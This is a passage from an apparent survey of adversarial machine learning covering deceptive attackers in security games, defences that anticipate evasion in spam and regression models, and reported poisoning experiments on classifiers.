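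The simulations use three models of attacker behaviour, of which quantal response is the simplest. SUQR replaces expected utility with a weighted sum of features such as coverage and reward. SHARP adds two parameters that describe how attackers distort the probability of meeting a patrol. The attacker plans its deception against one of these models, which may differ from the one the defender uses. The defender also optimises her model with a different algorithm from the one the attacker assumes. Each data point averages 60 games, ranging from zero-sum games to games with unrelated payoffs, and the defender has enough guards for half of the targets.

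With 12 targets and four rounds, an attacker who planned against quantal response had the following average payoffs per round.

| Defender's actual model | Attacker's average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Quantal response, as the attacker assumed | 1.03 |
| SUQR | 0.41 |
| SHARP | 0.20 |
| No manipulation | 0.03 |

Manipulating the data gained the attacker 1.00 when it knew which model the defender would fit. This gain fell by 62% when she used SUQR instead, and by 83% when she used SHARP. Most of the benefit therefore depended on knowing her model, although the attacker could still do well when it was wrong about her optimisation algorithm.

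A wrong assumption about the defender's model can even leave the attacker worse off than if it had not tried to deceive. In 12-target games, this happened when the attacker assumed the defender used SHARP but she used quantal response. Nguyen and Sinha attribute the loss to SHARP's complexity, citing experiments on image classifiers and other models in which complex surrogates also transferred poorly. A plausible explanation is that the attacker gives up some payoff to place attacks carefully so that they shift several SHARP parameters, but quantal response reduces all those attacks to a single number. The attacker would then lose that payoff without getting the patrol it planned for.

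When Nguyen and Sinha extended the game from four rounds to eight, the attacker's average payoff per round fell, though total earnings can still be higher in the longer game. They explain the fall partly by the immediate payoff that the attacker gives up with each deceptive attack and partly by the declining influence of later attacks. The previous round's attacks make up all of the defender's data in round 2, but only about a seventh of it in round 8. Part of the fall may also come from the search, which finds only local optima and has twice as many attacks to plan in the longer game.

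*The Art of Manipulation* (Nguyen and Sinha, 2022), an earlier version of the study, also reports that manipulation had less effect when the defender had enough guards for only 30% of the targets. With fewer guards, the attacker has fewer patrols to misdirect. Honest attacks also become more profitable, so she gives up more each time she deceives the defender. Deception may therefore be less of a problem for a badly understaffed park than for one with moderate resources.

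### What the baseline leaves out

The 0.03 figure for no manipulation comes from a game in which both sides play their equilibrium strategies and the defender does not learn. The increase from 0.03 to 1.03 therefore reflects both the defender starting to learn from data and the attacker starting to lie. The imitation studies use the same kind of baseline, so the 61% gain also combines these two changes.

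In the two-target example, the deceptive attacker earned 1.125 per later attack, compared with 0.75 in equilibrium, a gain of 0.375. An honest attacker facing the same learning defender earned 1.102, so about 94% of the gain came from the defender fitting one model to rational and erratic attackers together, and only about 6% came from the deception.

That proportion does not carry over to the repeated game, where a single rational attacker produces all the data. If that attacker always struck its best target, a defender who fitted quantal response would learn a very high $\lambda$. Rahman and colleagues prove that, under a standard condition, the value of the defender's best patrol against a quantal responder approaches her equilibrium value as $\lambda$ grows. Learning from an honest attacker might therefore lower her payoff only slightly, and most of the increase from 0.03 to 1.03 could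 be due to deception. There is no such result for SUQR or SHARP. A direct test would let the defender learn from an attacker who takes the best immediate payoff in every round, but Nguyen and Sinha do not report one.

Their results for the defender give some reason to run that test. She did much worse than in equilibrium whether or not the attacker knew her model. The attacker sometimes did worse than in equilibrium too, so at least some of her loss may not be due to successful deception. Both sides can do worse at once because most of these games are not zero-sum.

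GAMBO's comparison separates the two effects, because the defender learns in both the honest and the deceptive case. But unlike the repeated game, it leaves out the payoff that the attacker gives up during the learning phase. Neither study measures the full net benefit of deceiving a learning defender.

The equilibrium baseline also makes the defender look safer than she would be in practice, because it assumes that an indifferent attacker does what is best for her. In the two-target example, her baseline loss is 1/4, but she would lose 3/4 if the attacker chose B. Rahman and colleagues prove that a quantal attacker with very high $\lambda$ divides its attacks equally between tied targets, which would make her loss 1/2. In their two cyber-deception games, the tie-breaking assumption overstated the value of the defender's equilibrium strategy by about half a point in one and about seventeen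 points in the other. The choice between tied targets does not affect the attacker's payoff, so the 1.03 and 0.03 stand, but the defender's reported losses may be too large.

A defender can do worse against erratic attackers than in equilibrium against perfectly rational ones, even if no attacker is deceiving her. In the games of Rahman and colleagues, the defender's best achievable payoff was lowest at a $\lambda$ of about 0.5 and higher on both sides of it.

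Regret compares the defender's results with those of the best fixed patrol in hindsight, instead of with an equilibrium. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one strikes change arbitrarily between rounds. The defender combines an exact planning method with follow-the-perturbed-leader, a rule that adds random noise to past results before choosing the best strategy, and does not fit a behaviour model. If she learns after each round who attacked, her expected regret over $T$ rounds grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so her average regret per round is ten times smaller after 10,000 rounds than after 100.

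This guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence of attackers in response to earlier rounds. But each attacker gives its best reply to the current patrol, so none of them lies about its preferences. Regret also compares patrols against the same sequence of attackers, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a different patrol would have led to a less harmful sequence.

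## Simulated security games in which the defender expects to be misled

A wary defender, unlike the naive defenders in those simulations, allows for deception. She can try to work out how the honest attackers behave, as Butler and colleagues propose, or commit to using the data so that attackers gain nothing by lying, as Nguyen, Vu and colleagues propose.

### Working backwards from a manipulated estimate

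Butler and colleagues consider a deceiver who hides among honest attackers and chooses attacks as GAMBO would. The defender estimates the honest attackers' rationality, $\lambda_{\text{true}}$, from the combined records, so her estimate, $\lambda_{\text{learnt}}$, is wrong. But she knows how a deceiver would have produced that estimate, so she can ask which values of $\lambda_{\text{true}}$ could have led to it.

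In the two-target example, the deceiver's 25 attacks on B raised B's total from 10 to 35, while A's stayed at 40, and lowered the estimate from 1.39 to 0.13. The deceiver wants the estimate to be as low as possible, short of 0. Suppose the defender knows that 25 of the 75 attacks were deceptive. The deceiver would have lowered the estimate further if it could, so it must have put all 25 attacks on B. She subtracts them from B's total and recovers the true value, 1.39.

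The defender learns less from an estimate just above 0. The deceiver can produce this estimate whenever the honest attackers strike A at most three quarters of the time, often without putting all its attacks on B, so the true value could be anything from 0 to about 1.1.

Butler and colleagues prove that the true values consistent with a given estimate always form an interval. Suppose there is one recorded patrol and the deceiver makes $f$ attacks for each honest one. If $\bar U(\lambda)$ is the average utility of attackers with rationality $\lambda$, and $U_{\text{worst}}$ is the utility of the worst target, the lowest estimate the deceiver can produce satisfies

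$$\bar U(\lambda_{\min}) = \frac{\bar U(\lambda_{\text{true}}) + f\, U_{\text{worst}}}{1 + f}.$$

The highest estimate satisfies the same equation with the best target in place of the worst. Since $\bar U$ rises with $\lambda$, both limits are higher when the honest attackers are more rational.

The estimate that the deceiver chooses also never falls as $\lambda_{\text{true}}$ rises. Its later payoff depends on the honest attackers only through the estimate, so the deceiver ranks the possible estimates in the same way whatever $\lambda_{\text{true}}$ is. If it chose a lower estimate when the honest attackers were more rational, both estimates would have been within reach in both cases, and it would have made the same choice each time, which is a contradiction.

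This lets the defender find the ends of the interval by binary search. To find the upper end, she tests a value halfway along the range and computes the estimate a deceiver would choose if that were the true value. If the result is above her actual estimate, she discards the upper half of the range, and otherwise she discards the lower half. A similar search finds the lower end. Searching from 0 to 10 with an accuracy of 0.01 takes ten tests for each end, but each test requires solving the deceiver's whole optimisation problem.

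The argument so far assumes that honest attacks occur in exactly the proportions the model predicts, but a sample of 50 attacks rarely matches them. Butler and colleagues therefore separate random variation in the sample from the effect of $\lambda$. They assign each honest attack a random number between 0 and 1 and divide that range into one segment per target, ordered from the worst target to the best. Each segment's length is the probability that its target is attacked. In the example, B's segment runs from 0 to 0.5 at $\lambda = 0$ and from 0 to 0.27 at $\lambda = 1$, so an attacker whose random number is 0.4 would strike B in the first case and A in the second. For any fixed set of random numbers, raising $\lambda$ can only move attacks to better targets, so the search still works.

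The defender does not know which random numbers were drawn, so in the experiments she repeats the search with ten sets of random numbers and takes the smallest interval that covers all ten results. The interval may still miss the true value. Adding more sets can widen it but never narrow it.

### A patrol for two kinds of attacker

The defender still has to choose a patrol. She knows that the deceiver will strike its best target once learning is over, while the honest attackers will continue to make mistakes. For each target $j$ that the deceiver might strike, she solves

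$$\max_x \; f\, U^d_j(x_j) + \min_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \sum_i q_i(x;\lambda)\, U^d_i(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U^a_j(x_j) \ge U^a_i(x_i) \text{ for all } i,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a grid of values across the interval. The first term is her payoff against the deceiver, weighted by its share of the attacks. The second is her payoff against the honest attackers if their rationality is the worst for her within the interval. The constraint ensures that $j$ really is the deceiver's best target. She then uses the best of the resulting patrols.

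In the two-target example, the wary defender has worked out that $\lambda_{\text{true}}$ is 1.39, so she guards A about 71.6% of the time instead of 62.5%. This reduces the deceiver's payoff per later attack from 1.125 to 0.85. The defender's average loss over all attackers falls only from 0.431 to 0.414, because the new patrol is slightly worse against the honest majority.

Most of that improvement does not depend on recovering the true $\lambda$. If the defender kept the false estimate of 0.13 for the honest attackers but planned separately for a rational one, she would guard A 75% of the time and her average loss would be 0.417. Butler and colleagues compare the complete method only with a fully naive defender, so their results do not show how much each part contributes in larger games.

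### Naive and wary defenders compared

Butler and colleagues tested the method mainly on random games with 20 targets and enough guards to cover a fifth of them. The records covered five patrols with 50 honest attacks each, plus the deceiver's attacks, and each data point averaged more than 200 games. The wary defender earned significantly more than the naive one, and the deceiver earned significantly less against the wary defender. As the deceiver's share of the attacks grew, the naive defender's payoff fell steeply, while the wary defender's fell only gradually. Games with 30 targets showed the same pattern.

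Against a wary defender, the deceiver earned less as its share of the attacks grew, even though a larger share gives it more control over the data and widens the interval of possible true values. Butler and colleagues explain that the defender knows this share and plans more for a rational attacker as the share rises. The same happens in the two-target example, where the deceiver's payoff per later attack is 1.06 if it makes one attack in eleven, 0.85 if it makes one in three, and 0.75, its equilibrium payoff, if it makes at least three in eight.

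Searching for the interval takes much longer than choosing the patrol. The patrol calculation took less than ten minutes for games with 500 targets. The search time grew in proportion to the number of targets, but reached the 100-minute limit with far fewer targets.

### Committing to a response in advance

In the study by Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, a single attacker keeps imitating its chosen $\lambda$ after the defender has learned it, so the records contain no honest attacks to recover. The defender instead announces which patrol she will use for each value of $\lambda$ she might learn, and the attacker considers those patrols when choosing which value to imitate. Gan and colleagues devised similar policies for faked payoffs.

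To make the problem finite, the algorithm divides the range of $\lambda$ into intervals and assigns one patrol to each. Against a fixed patrol, the attacker gets a higher payoff by being more rational, so it will always imitate the value at the upper end of some interval. The algorithm tries each of these values as the one the defender wants the attacker to choose. For every other interval, she threatens the patrol that minimises the attacker's payoff. For the chosen interval, she picks the best patrol for herself among those that give the attacker at least as high a payoff as any of the threats. The algorithm solves each case by approximating the curved payoff functions with straight segments, then keeps the case that is best for the defender.

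Two patrols are enough. Suppose the defender wants the attacker to imitate $\lambda^*$. She can use her preferred patrol whenever she learns a value of $\lambda^*$ or less, and the threat against the most rational type whenever she learns a higher value. The attacker's best choice in the lower range is $\lambda^*$, and its best choice in the upper range is the maximum $\lambda$, where it gets no more than the threat allows.

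In Nguyen, Vu and colleagues' two-target game, random attacks reduced the naive defender's payoff from 10 to −9.5. If the defender instead announces that she will guard target 1 whatever she learns, the attacker gets 0.5 from random attacks and 1 from honest ones, so it attacks honestly and she gets 10.

In experiments with 100 random games per data point, this kind of commitment recovered much of what the defender lost to deception. The attacker switched from imitating small values of $\lambda$ to imitating values close to 10, the highest allowed, and so behaved almost rationally. The algorithm took about 25 minutes for 100 targets, whereas solving the original problem without the approximations took more than four hours for a single game with 20 targets.

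A defender who commits in advance need not plan for the worst case. In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, the leader starts with a probability for each type of follower, and the follower plans ahead and is as patient as she is. If payoffs are random and meet a condition on how they are drawn, the probability that she can benefit from learning approaches 1 as the number of possible types grows. In the standard pricing problem, by contrast, a patient buyer can prevent the seller from gaining anything by learning. The paper also suggests that learning generally does not help a leader who maximises her worst-case payoff over all types. Butler and colleagues' defender is in a better position than that leader because she first uses the records to narrow the range over which she considers the worst case.

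### One step further

Both kinds of wary defender depend on what the attacker expects of them. Butler and colleagues place the deceiver and the wary defender at level 2. This defender allows for attackers at levels 0, 1 and 2, but the deceiver expects only a naive defender. They define higher levels in the same way, with each attacker expecting a defender one level below it, but develop the defence only for level 2.

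A level 3 deceiver can exploit the defender's backward reasoning. Suppose the honest attackers in the two-target example choose at random and strike each target 25 times. If the deceiver adds 15 attacks on A and 10 on B, the records again show 40 attacks on A and 35 on B. The defender concludes that $\lambda_{\text{true}}$ is 1.39 when it is 0, and guards A 71.6% of the time. The deceiver then earns 0.85 per later attack. A level 2 deceiver would have pushed the estimate down towards 0, so the defender would have guarded A 75% of the time and the deceiver would have earned 0.75 per later attack.

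She can avoid this by assuming only that the deceiver made 25 attacks, and nothing about how it chose them. The same records are then consistent with any true value from 0 to 1.39. If she plans for the worst of these, she guards A 75% of the time, so the level 3 deceiver gains nothing. If the true value were 1.39, this extra caution would raise her average loss by only about 0.002. In games with more targets, a wider interval might raise her loss by more.

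The defender who commits in advance has the opposite problem, because her threats work only if the attacker knows about them. In Nguyen, Vu and colleagues' two-target game, an attacker who has not heard the announcement may choose targets at random, expecting to mislead a naive defender. If the defender then guards target 1 as promised, she gets −45 on average, compared with the −9.5 she would have got by taking those choices at face value.

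Researchers usually assume players' levels of reasoning rather than measure them. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), which models a human defending a cloud system against an attacking bot, puts the human at level 1 and the bot at level 0. It describes this as an assumption about who is more sophisticated rather than a claim that the recorded actions fit those levels. In the general theory it draws on, a player believes that opponents are spread over all lower levels in proportions given by a Poisson distribution. If the distribution's mean is 1.5, a level 2 player expects 40% of opponents to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1.

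The numbering of levels also affects which side is a step ahead. In *Bilateral Cognitive Security Games in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Injection Attacks* (2025), a defender at level $k$ responds to attackers below level $k$, while an attacker at level $k$ responds to a defender at the same level. The attacker is therefore one step ahead when the levels are equal, whereas in Butler and colleagues' scheme the defender is.

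### What the defender has to know

To work backwards, the defender needs to know the attackers' payoffs, the patrols they faced and the deceiver's share of the attacks. She must also be right in assuming that the honest attackers share a single $\lambda$. *Limitations of Data-Based Decision Making* (Kinsey, 2024) presents the method again with the 2021 experiments, and its problem statement includes "some knowledge of the deceptive attacker's capability".

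The share of deceptive attacks is probably the hardest of these to learn. With one recorded patrol, 40 attacks on A and 35 on B could equally have come from 75 honest attackers with $\lambda = 0.13$, or from 50 honest attackers with $\lambda = 1.39$ and a deceiver who made the other 25. If the defender thinks that only 10 of the attacks were deceptive, she infers a true $\lambda$ of 0.47. Her patrol hardly changes in this example, from 71.6% to 70.7% coverage of A. In the experiments, however, she always knew the correct share, so they did not test how much such errors matter in larger games.

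A defender who does not know the deceiver's share of the attacks could check whether later attacks fit her model. In the two-target example, the naive defender expects about 52 of the next 100 attacks to hit A. If the deceiver stops pretending and its share stays the same, about 78 will. In the simulations with a single learning phase, she cannot act on this difference.

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) tests this kind of wariness in a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round a sender offers a receiver part of a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the receiver refuses. The receiver can recognise senders who make random offers and senders who try to keep as much as possible, but she cannot model one who reasons about her beliefs. Such a sender starts with a generous offer so that she takes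 it for a random sender, then offers very little. She accepts because refusing would not change a random sender's behaviour. On average the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on its type.

The wary receiver compares both the pattern of offers and her total earnings with simulations of every type of sender she knows. If no type fits, she refuses all further offers, which lowers both players' earnings. In a zero-sum game, she would switch to the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff. The sender knows about these checks and adapts to them, but to keep passing as random it has to vary its offers and leave her with roughly as much as a random sender would. This narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings.

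Alon and colleagues also varied the strictness of the two checks, running 50 simulations for each of 25 combinations. Under all but the most lenient settings, a sender who wanted to keep at least half the money stopped playing along altogether. But strict checks led the receiver to mistake genuinely random senders for deceivers and refuse their offers, which lowered her earnings.

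## Predictors trained to anticipate an attacker's response

The defenders in the security games had to interpret records that an attacker might already have shaped. But the owner of a spam filter who trains it on ordinary email and then leaves it in place is the leader, and spammers rewrite their messages in response. Security researchers call it evasion when an attacker changes the inputs to a finished model but leaves the training data alone. The owner can account for the rewriting by differentiating through it during training, using the forward or reverse methods described earlier. In performative prediction terms, she is looking for the optimal model rather than a stable one.

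A defender who ignores the attacker's response can end up with a much lower payoff. In Naveiro and Ríos Insua's toy game, the attacker copies the defender's number $d$, and the defender's best choice gives her a payoff of 12.25. If she assumed that the attacker would stay at 0, she would expect a payoff of 70 from $d = -10$ but get −30.

### How anticipation changes a predictor

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) treats all email senders, honest or not, as a single follower. The filter scores each email by a weighted sum of its features and blocks it if the score is above zero. Senders want low scores, but changing an email carries a penalty proportional to the squared distance its features move. Their best reply is to move each email directly against the filter's weights, the direction in which the score falls fastest.

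If the senders' loss is the score, and they care equally about every email, all scores fall by the same amount $\kappa$. A support vector machine is normally trained to give spam a score of at least 1 and legitimate email a score of at most −1. When training anticipates the senders, these targets rise to $1 + \kappa$ and $\kappa - 1$. $\kappa$ grows with the squared length of the weight vector, so senders gain more from each change when the filter has large weights.

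Similar reasoning applies to a learner who predicts a number. Suppose that she predicts the quality $y$ of a product from one feature $x$, that $y = x$ for every product, and that a rival wants all her predictions to be 0. She predicts $wx$. The rival replaces $x$ with the $\hat x$ that minimises

$$(w\hat x)^2 + \gamma(\hat x - x)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ measures how costly it is to alter the feature. Her prediction after the attack is $wx/(1 + w^2/\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 4$, an ordinary learner, who chooses $w = 1$ because it fits the clean data perfectly, ends up predicting $0.8x$. An anticipating learner chooses $w = 2$. The rival then halves the feature, and her prediction is exactly $x$.

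### Tests on later email and on altered wine data

Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four collections of real email. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000 in a collection, then tested it on the later messages, which they split chronologically into 20 periods. Across the four collections, this gave 80 comparisons between any two filters. A filter trained to anticipate senders with a logistic loss did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5.

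It also beat a filter trained to withstand whatever senders could do to hurt it most, by 48 comparisons to 9. Spammers want their messages delivered, which is not quite the same as wanting the filter to fail, and the worst-case filter was trained against the wrong changes. The order of play mattered much less, since the score against a Nash filter, which assumes that both sides move at once, was only 16 to 14.

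The spammers in these collections had never seen any of the filters. The experiment therefore tests whether the predicted changes resemble how spam changed over time, and is weaker evidence about a spammer who has studied a particular filter. In a collection covering only three months, most methods performed about equally well, probably because the spam had little time to change. The advantage also shrank as the training set grew, and most game-based filters took much longer to train.

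Naveiro and Ríos Insua used records of 4,898 white wines, each with 11 measurements and a quality score from 0 to 10. In their scenario, a producer predicts quality from the measurements, and a rival brand alters the measurements to push every prediction towards 0. The producer trains on two thirds of the wines, and the rival attacks the remaining third after seeing the trained model. One version of the producer uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The other anticipates the rival, and training it requires differentiating through an attack on about 36,000 numbers. Training took a little over two minutes on a laptop processor.

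The anticipating learner had a lower root mean squared error than ridge regression whenever the rival altered the data. Ridge regression's error rose as the rival gave more weight to the predictions relative to the cost of altering the data, while the anticipating learner's error stayed almost constant. When the rival had no reason to attack, the two learners gave the same results. The anticipating learner was given the rival's exact target and costs, so these results are close to the best that anticipation could achieve.

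### Ties and the pessimistic classifier

Two spam messages may be equally profitable and equally likely to get through, while only one infects the reader's computer. An optimistic learner plans for the harmless message and a pessimistic learner plans for the infected one. The optimistic assumption is easier to defend in poisoning, where the follower is a learner whose objective doesn't include harming the leader, than in spam filtering, where the follower is a spammer who has no reason to help the filter's owner.

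Brückner and Scheffer take the pessimistic view of ties, but this makes no difference in the cases they can solve. The senders' loss is convex, and the penalty for changing an email grows with the squared distance. If two different changes tied for best, a change halfway between them would be better than either, so there are no ties in the features that the filter uses.

In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) drop both assumptions. Their attacker writes new spam by choosing how often each of 1,000 words appears, and faces no penalty for departing from earlier spam. They prove that this attacker can have several best replies. But the tied replies in their proof are settings that generate the same message and would do the learner the same harm, so the proof does not show that pessimism changes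 the classifier.

Their solution method can also miss the defender's best choice. It searches for a point where the learner's fixed-model gradient is zero and where small changes to the attack affect neither side's loss. The toy game has no such point, because its fixed-model gradient is −7 everywhere, but the defender's best choice is −3.5. The theorem behind the method excludes this case by assuming that the attacker's loss rises at least in proportion to the attack's distance from the best reply. A smooth loss is flat at its lowest point, so the assumption can hold only where all nearby attacks are equally good. The main evidence for the method is therefore its performance.

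Benfield and colleagues tested it on 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and about 3.2 million real and fake Amazon reviews of phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. They trained on the earliest 2,000 items in each set and tested on each later year separately. Their performance measure is zero for a classifier that labels everything as spam, whereas the more common F1 score can be high for such a classifier.

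On the emails, ordinary logistic regression got steadily worse over the years. The pessimistic classifier was generally worse than logistic regression up to 2001 and better later. On the reviews, the pessimistic classifier was worse or no better than logistic regression in 2004 and 2005 and consistently better afterwards. Brückner and Scheffer's model beat the pessimistic classifier on the reviews until 2006, but lost to every version of it from 2012 to 2014.

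The seven versions of the pessimistic classifier differed in how much data the attacker could add. In most years at least one version outperformed Brückner and Scheffer's model, though not necessarily the same one each year, and a defender would have to pick a version before the later emails arrived. The results also depended heavily on the word frequencies from which the attacker's search started. Starting from samples of real messages worked most consistently, so some of the improvement may come from the starting point and not from the pessimistic treatment of ties. *Countering adversarial evasion* (2025) extends the pessimistic approach to regression.

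### Why the squared-error case can be solved exactly

In most of these games, the learner's search may stop at a local optimum. When both sides use squared error and the predictor is linear, she can find the global one. Suppose that the attacker wants the prediction for item $i$ to be $z_i$. After its best change to the features $x_i$, the prediction is

$$\frac{w^{\top}x_i + \alpha z_i}{1 + \alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|w\|^2}{\gamma}.$$

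This is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the attacker's target, and larger model weights move it towards the target. Substituting the formula removes the lower level of the bilevel problem, but the fraction makes the remaining problem non-convex.

A change of variables removes the fraction. Let

$$\tilde w = \frac{2w}{\sqrt{\gamma}\,(1+\alpha)}, \qquad \tilde\alpha = \frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha + 1}.$$

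The prediction is now a linear function of $\tilde w$ and $\tilde\alpha$, and the definition of $\alpha$ becomes $\|\tilde w\|^2 + \tilde\alpha^2 = 1$. The learner therefore solves an ordinary least-squares problem whose solution must lie on a sphere of radius 1. In the one-feature example, $w = 1$ becomes the point $(\tilde w, \tilde\alpha) = (0.8, -0.6)$ and $w = 2$ becomes $(1, 0)$.

A sphere is not a convex set, so there can still be local optima, but she can recognise the global one. On the sphere, $\|\tilde w\|^2 + \tilde\alpha^2 - 1$ is zero, so adding any multiple $\lambda$ of it to her loss does not change the loss there. If the sum is convex for some $\lambda$ and reaches its lowest value at a point on the sphere, no other point on the sphere has a lower loss. A theorem called the S-lemma guarantees that such a $\lambda$ exists.

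*Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies the S-lemma to the version with the fraction. An earlier exact method had to solve about 30 semidefinite programs, which are convex problems with a matrix constraint. The new method needs only one, which it then reduces to a second-order cone program, a simpler kind of convex problem. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, this cut the time from about two hours to 0.4 seconds. On red wine data, where the seller wanted to inflate low scores, the exact methods had lower average errors than both ridge regression and Brückner and Scheffer's method.

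The sphere version came a year later. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, from April 2026, adds a simple algorithm for solving it that keeps two copies of the solution. It repeatedly moves one towards lower squared error, rescales the other to lie on the sphere, and pulls the two together. Each round solves a linear system with the same matrix, so the algorithm factorises that matrix only once.

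On data with 15,000 examples, 30,000 features and almost all entries zero, the new solver took 0.7 seconds, compared with 342 seconds for the cone program and 1.3 seconds for the best earlier iterative solver. On dense data, it was only about twice as fast as the cone program. With 90,000 examples and 30,000 features, the earlier iterative solver was about three times faster than the new one.

The standard optimality conditions are not enough by themselves to guarantee a global optimum, although the paper argues that the algorithm always reaches one because it converges to a point that satisfies them. In the one-feature example, the conditions also hold at $w = -2$, where the prediction after the attack is $-x$, the worst possible outcome. The learner would also need to check the convexity condition on $\lambda$. In the paper's tests on real data, though, the algorithm's loss was within 0.01%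 of the exact solution's.

### When the defender is wrong about the attacker

An exact solution does not help a learner who has assumed the wrong attacker. The table shows the predictions in the one-feature example, where the correct prediction is always $x$ and the anticipating learner has assumed $\gamma = 4$.

| | Nobody attacks | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 4$ | $\gamma = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
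| Ordinary learner, $w = 1$ | $x$ | $0.5x$ | $0.8x$ | $0.94x$ |
| Anticipating learner, $w = 2$ | $2x$ | $0.4x$ | $x$ | $1.6x$ |

If altering the data is easier than she assumed, her large weight gives the attacker more influence. If it is harder, she corrects for changes the attacker does not make. She does better than the ordinary learner only if the true $\gamma$ is between 2 and about 5.5.

Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, object that most game-based defences assume common knowledge, meaning that the players know each other's payoffs, although attackers try to hide theirs. In a Bayesian game, each player has a private type and the others know only the probabilities of the types. Großhans and co-workers used such a game for regression in 2013. Rios Insua and colleagues consider the assumptions of a Bayesian game still too strong, because the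 players must agree on the probabilities and know that they agree.

Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, is a method for advising only the defender. She describes her uncertainty about the attacker with her own probabilities, works out how likely each attack is, and chooses what is best for her on average. Suppose the learner in the example thinks an attack with $\gamma = 4$ and no attack are equally likely. The weight that minimises her expected squared error is then about 1.07. Choosing $w = 2$ would make that error about 30 times as large.

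Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, apply the idea to spam. Their defender first learns from clean data what spam and legitimate email look like. When an email $x'$ arrives, she considers every original message $x$ that a spammer could have turned into it, and calculates

$$p(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_x P(x \to x')\, p(x \mid \text{spam}),$$

where $P(x \to x')$ is the probability that a spammer who starts with $x$ would send $x'$. To estimate it, she simulates many spammers with randomly drawn gains, costs and beliefs about the filter, finds the best attack for each, and counts how many choose $x'$.

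Suppose the word "meeting" appears in 20% of legitimate emails and 1% of unaltered spam. An ordinary filter treats the word as strong evidence that an email is legitimate. If the defender thinks half of the spammers whose messages lack the word will add it, she expects to see it in about 50% of spam, and the word becomes evidence of spam. If she thinks only one in ten will add it, she expects it in 11% of spam, and the word is still evidence that the email is legitimate, but much weaker evidence.

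The hardest part is estimating what spammers believe about the filter. Those beliefs depend on how they think the defender sees them, which leads to the same levels of reasoning as in the security games. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the defender has no more information and using a vague probability distribution there. As a shortcut, she can assume that the spammer's estimate of the chance of being caught is close to her own estimate of the chance that the email is spam.

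Rios Insua and colleagues tested spam filters on a public dataset, allowing spammers to add one word typical of legitimate email. A standard naive Bayes filter, which treats words as independent, classified 88.6% of emails correctly before the attack. After the attack, it classified 76.1% correctly and missed half of the spam. The filter based on adversarial risk analysis classified 91.9% correctly and missed 18% of the spam. This method needs an explicit probability for every possible email, so it is limited to simple models like naive Bayes unless a more elaborate model of the data is used.

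If nobody attacks, a learner that prepared for an attack loses accuracy, by an amount that depends on how strongly it prepared. In the one-feature example, choosing $w = 2$ doubles every prediction, so a learner that would have made no errors is wrong by 100%. Naveiro and Ríos Insua's wine experiment does not measure this loss, because their learner knew when the rival had no reason to attack and trained accordingly.

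The early years in Benfield and colleagues' experiments are a better guide because the emails and reviews had less time to change. The pessimistic classifier was usually worse than logistic regression in those years. They attribute this to training on artificial spam that did not yet resemble real spam. Results were best when the attacker could add only 5% or 7.5% as much spam as the training set already contained. For email, 25% was the worst setting in every year but one.

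Some filters showed no loss of accuracy from anticipating an attacker. In Brückner and Scheffer's three-month collection, where training and test emails were very similar, the filters that anticipated a linear or logistic loss did slightly better than most of the others. Rios Insua and colleagues report that their filter was more accurate than naive Bayes had been on unaltered email, and suggest that preparing for an attacker has a regularising effect that can improve classifiers in general.

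## Poisoning experiments on classifiers and neural networks

Unlike the spammers and wine sellers in those experiments, a poisoner has to predict how a model will turn out after training on the altered data. Most attacks only approximate this prediction. Some hold the model fixed, others follow it for a few training steps, and at least one follows it through all of training. Experiments, nearly all on image classifiers, give some idea of how much each approximation reduces the damage.

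### Linear classifiers and small training sets

According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, Biggio and co-workers were the first to poison support vector machines, in 2012. They used implicit differentiation, which captures the learner's full response if it trains to the optimum of a convex problem. Their small test used 100 training images of the digits 1 and 7, with up to 9% poison, according to Lu and colleagues. Other researchers extended the method to ridge regression and similar linear models. A 2017 attack on a deep network also used it, but froze every layer except the last, leaving only a logistic classifier to poison.

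The back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues, which runs a shortened training procedure backwards, can take all the layers into account. They first tried it on spam and ransomware detectors with 100 training examples each, and let the attacker add up to 20 more. When the attacker controlled about 15% of the data, the error rates of two linear spam filters rose to as much as 30%, and that of a neural network with ten hidden neurons reached 25%.

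They also poisoned a logistic regression model trained to read handwritten digits from 1,000 images. Poisoning less than 6% of the training images almost doubled the model's error rate, and did far more harm than giving the same number of images random wrong labels. In another test, the attacker wanted the model to read 8s as 3s and did not care about the other digits. Poisoning less than 4% of the images raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

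With ten poisoned images among 1,000, the attack slightly raised the error rate of a convolutional network (a neural network designed for images) with more than 450,000 parameters, but the increase was not significant. The same number of poisoned images raised the error rate of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random wrong labels raised it only to 2.1%. This first trial used only three digits and 1% poison, so it left open whether the network was hard to poison or the attack was too small.

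Small training sets also make poisoning look easier than it is. Lu and colleagues ran the support vector machine attack and the back-gradient attack on training sets of different sizes, always with 3% poison, and found that both did less damage as the sets grew. This differs from the earlier example of a learner who estimates a mean, where doubling both the clean and poisoned points leaves the mean unchanged. A likely reason for the difference is that a classifier trained on very few examples fits each of them closely.

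### Total gradient descent ascent

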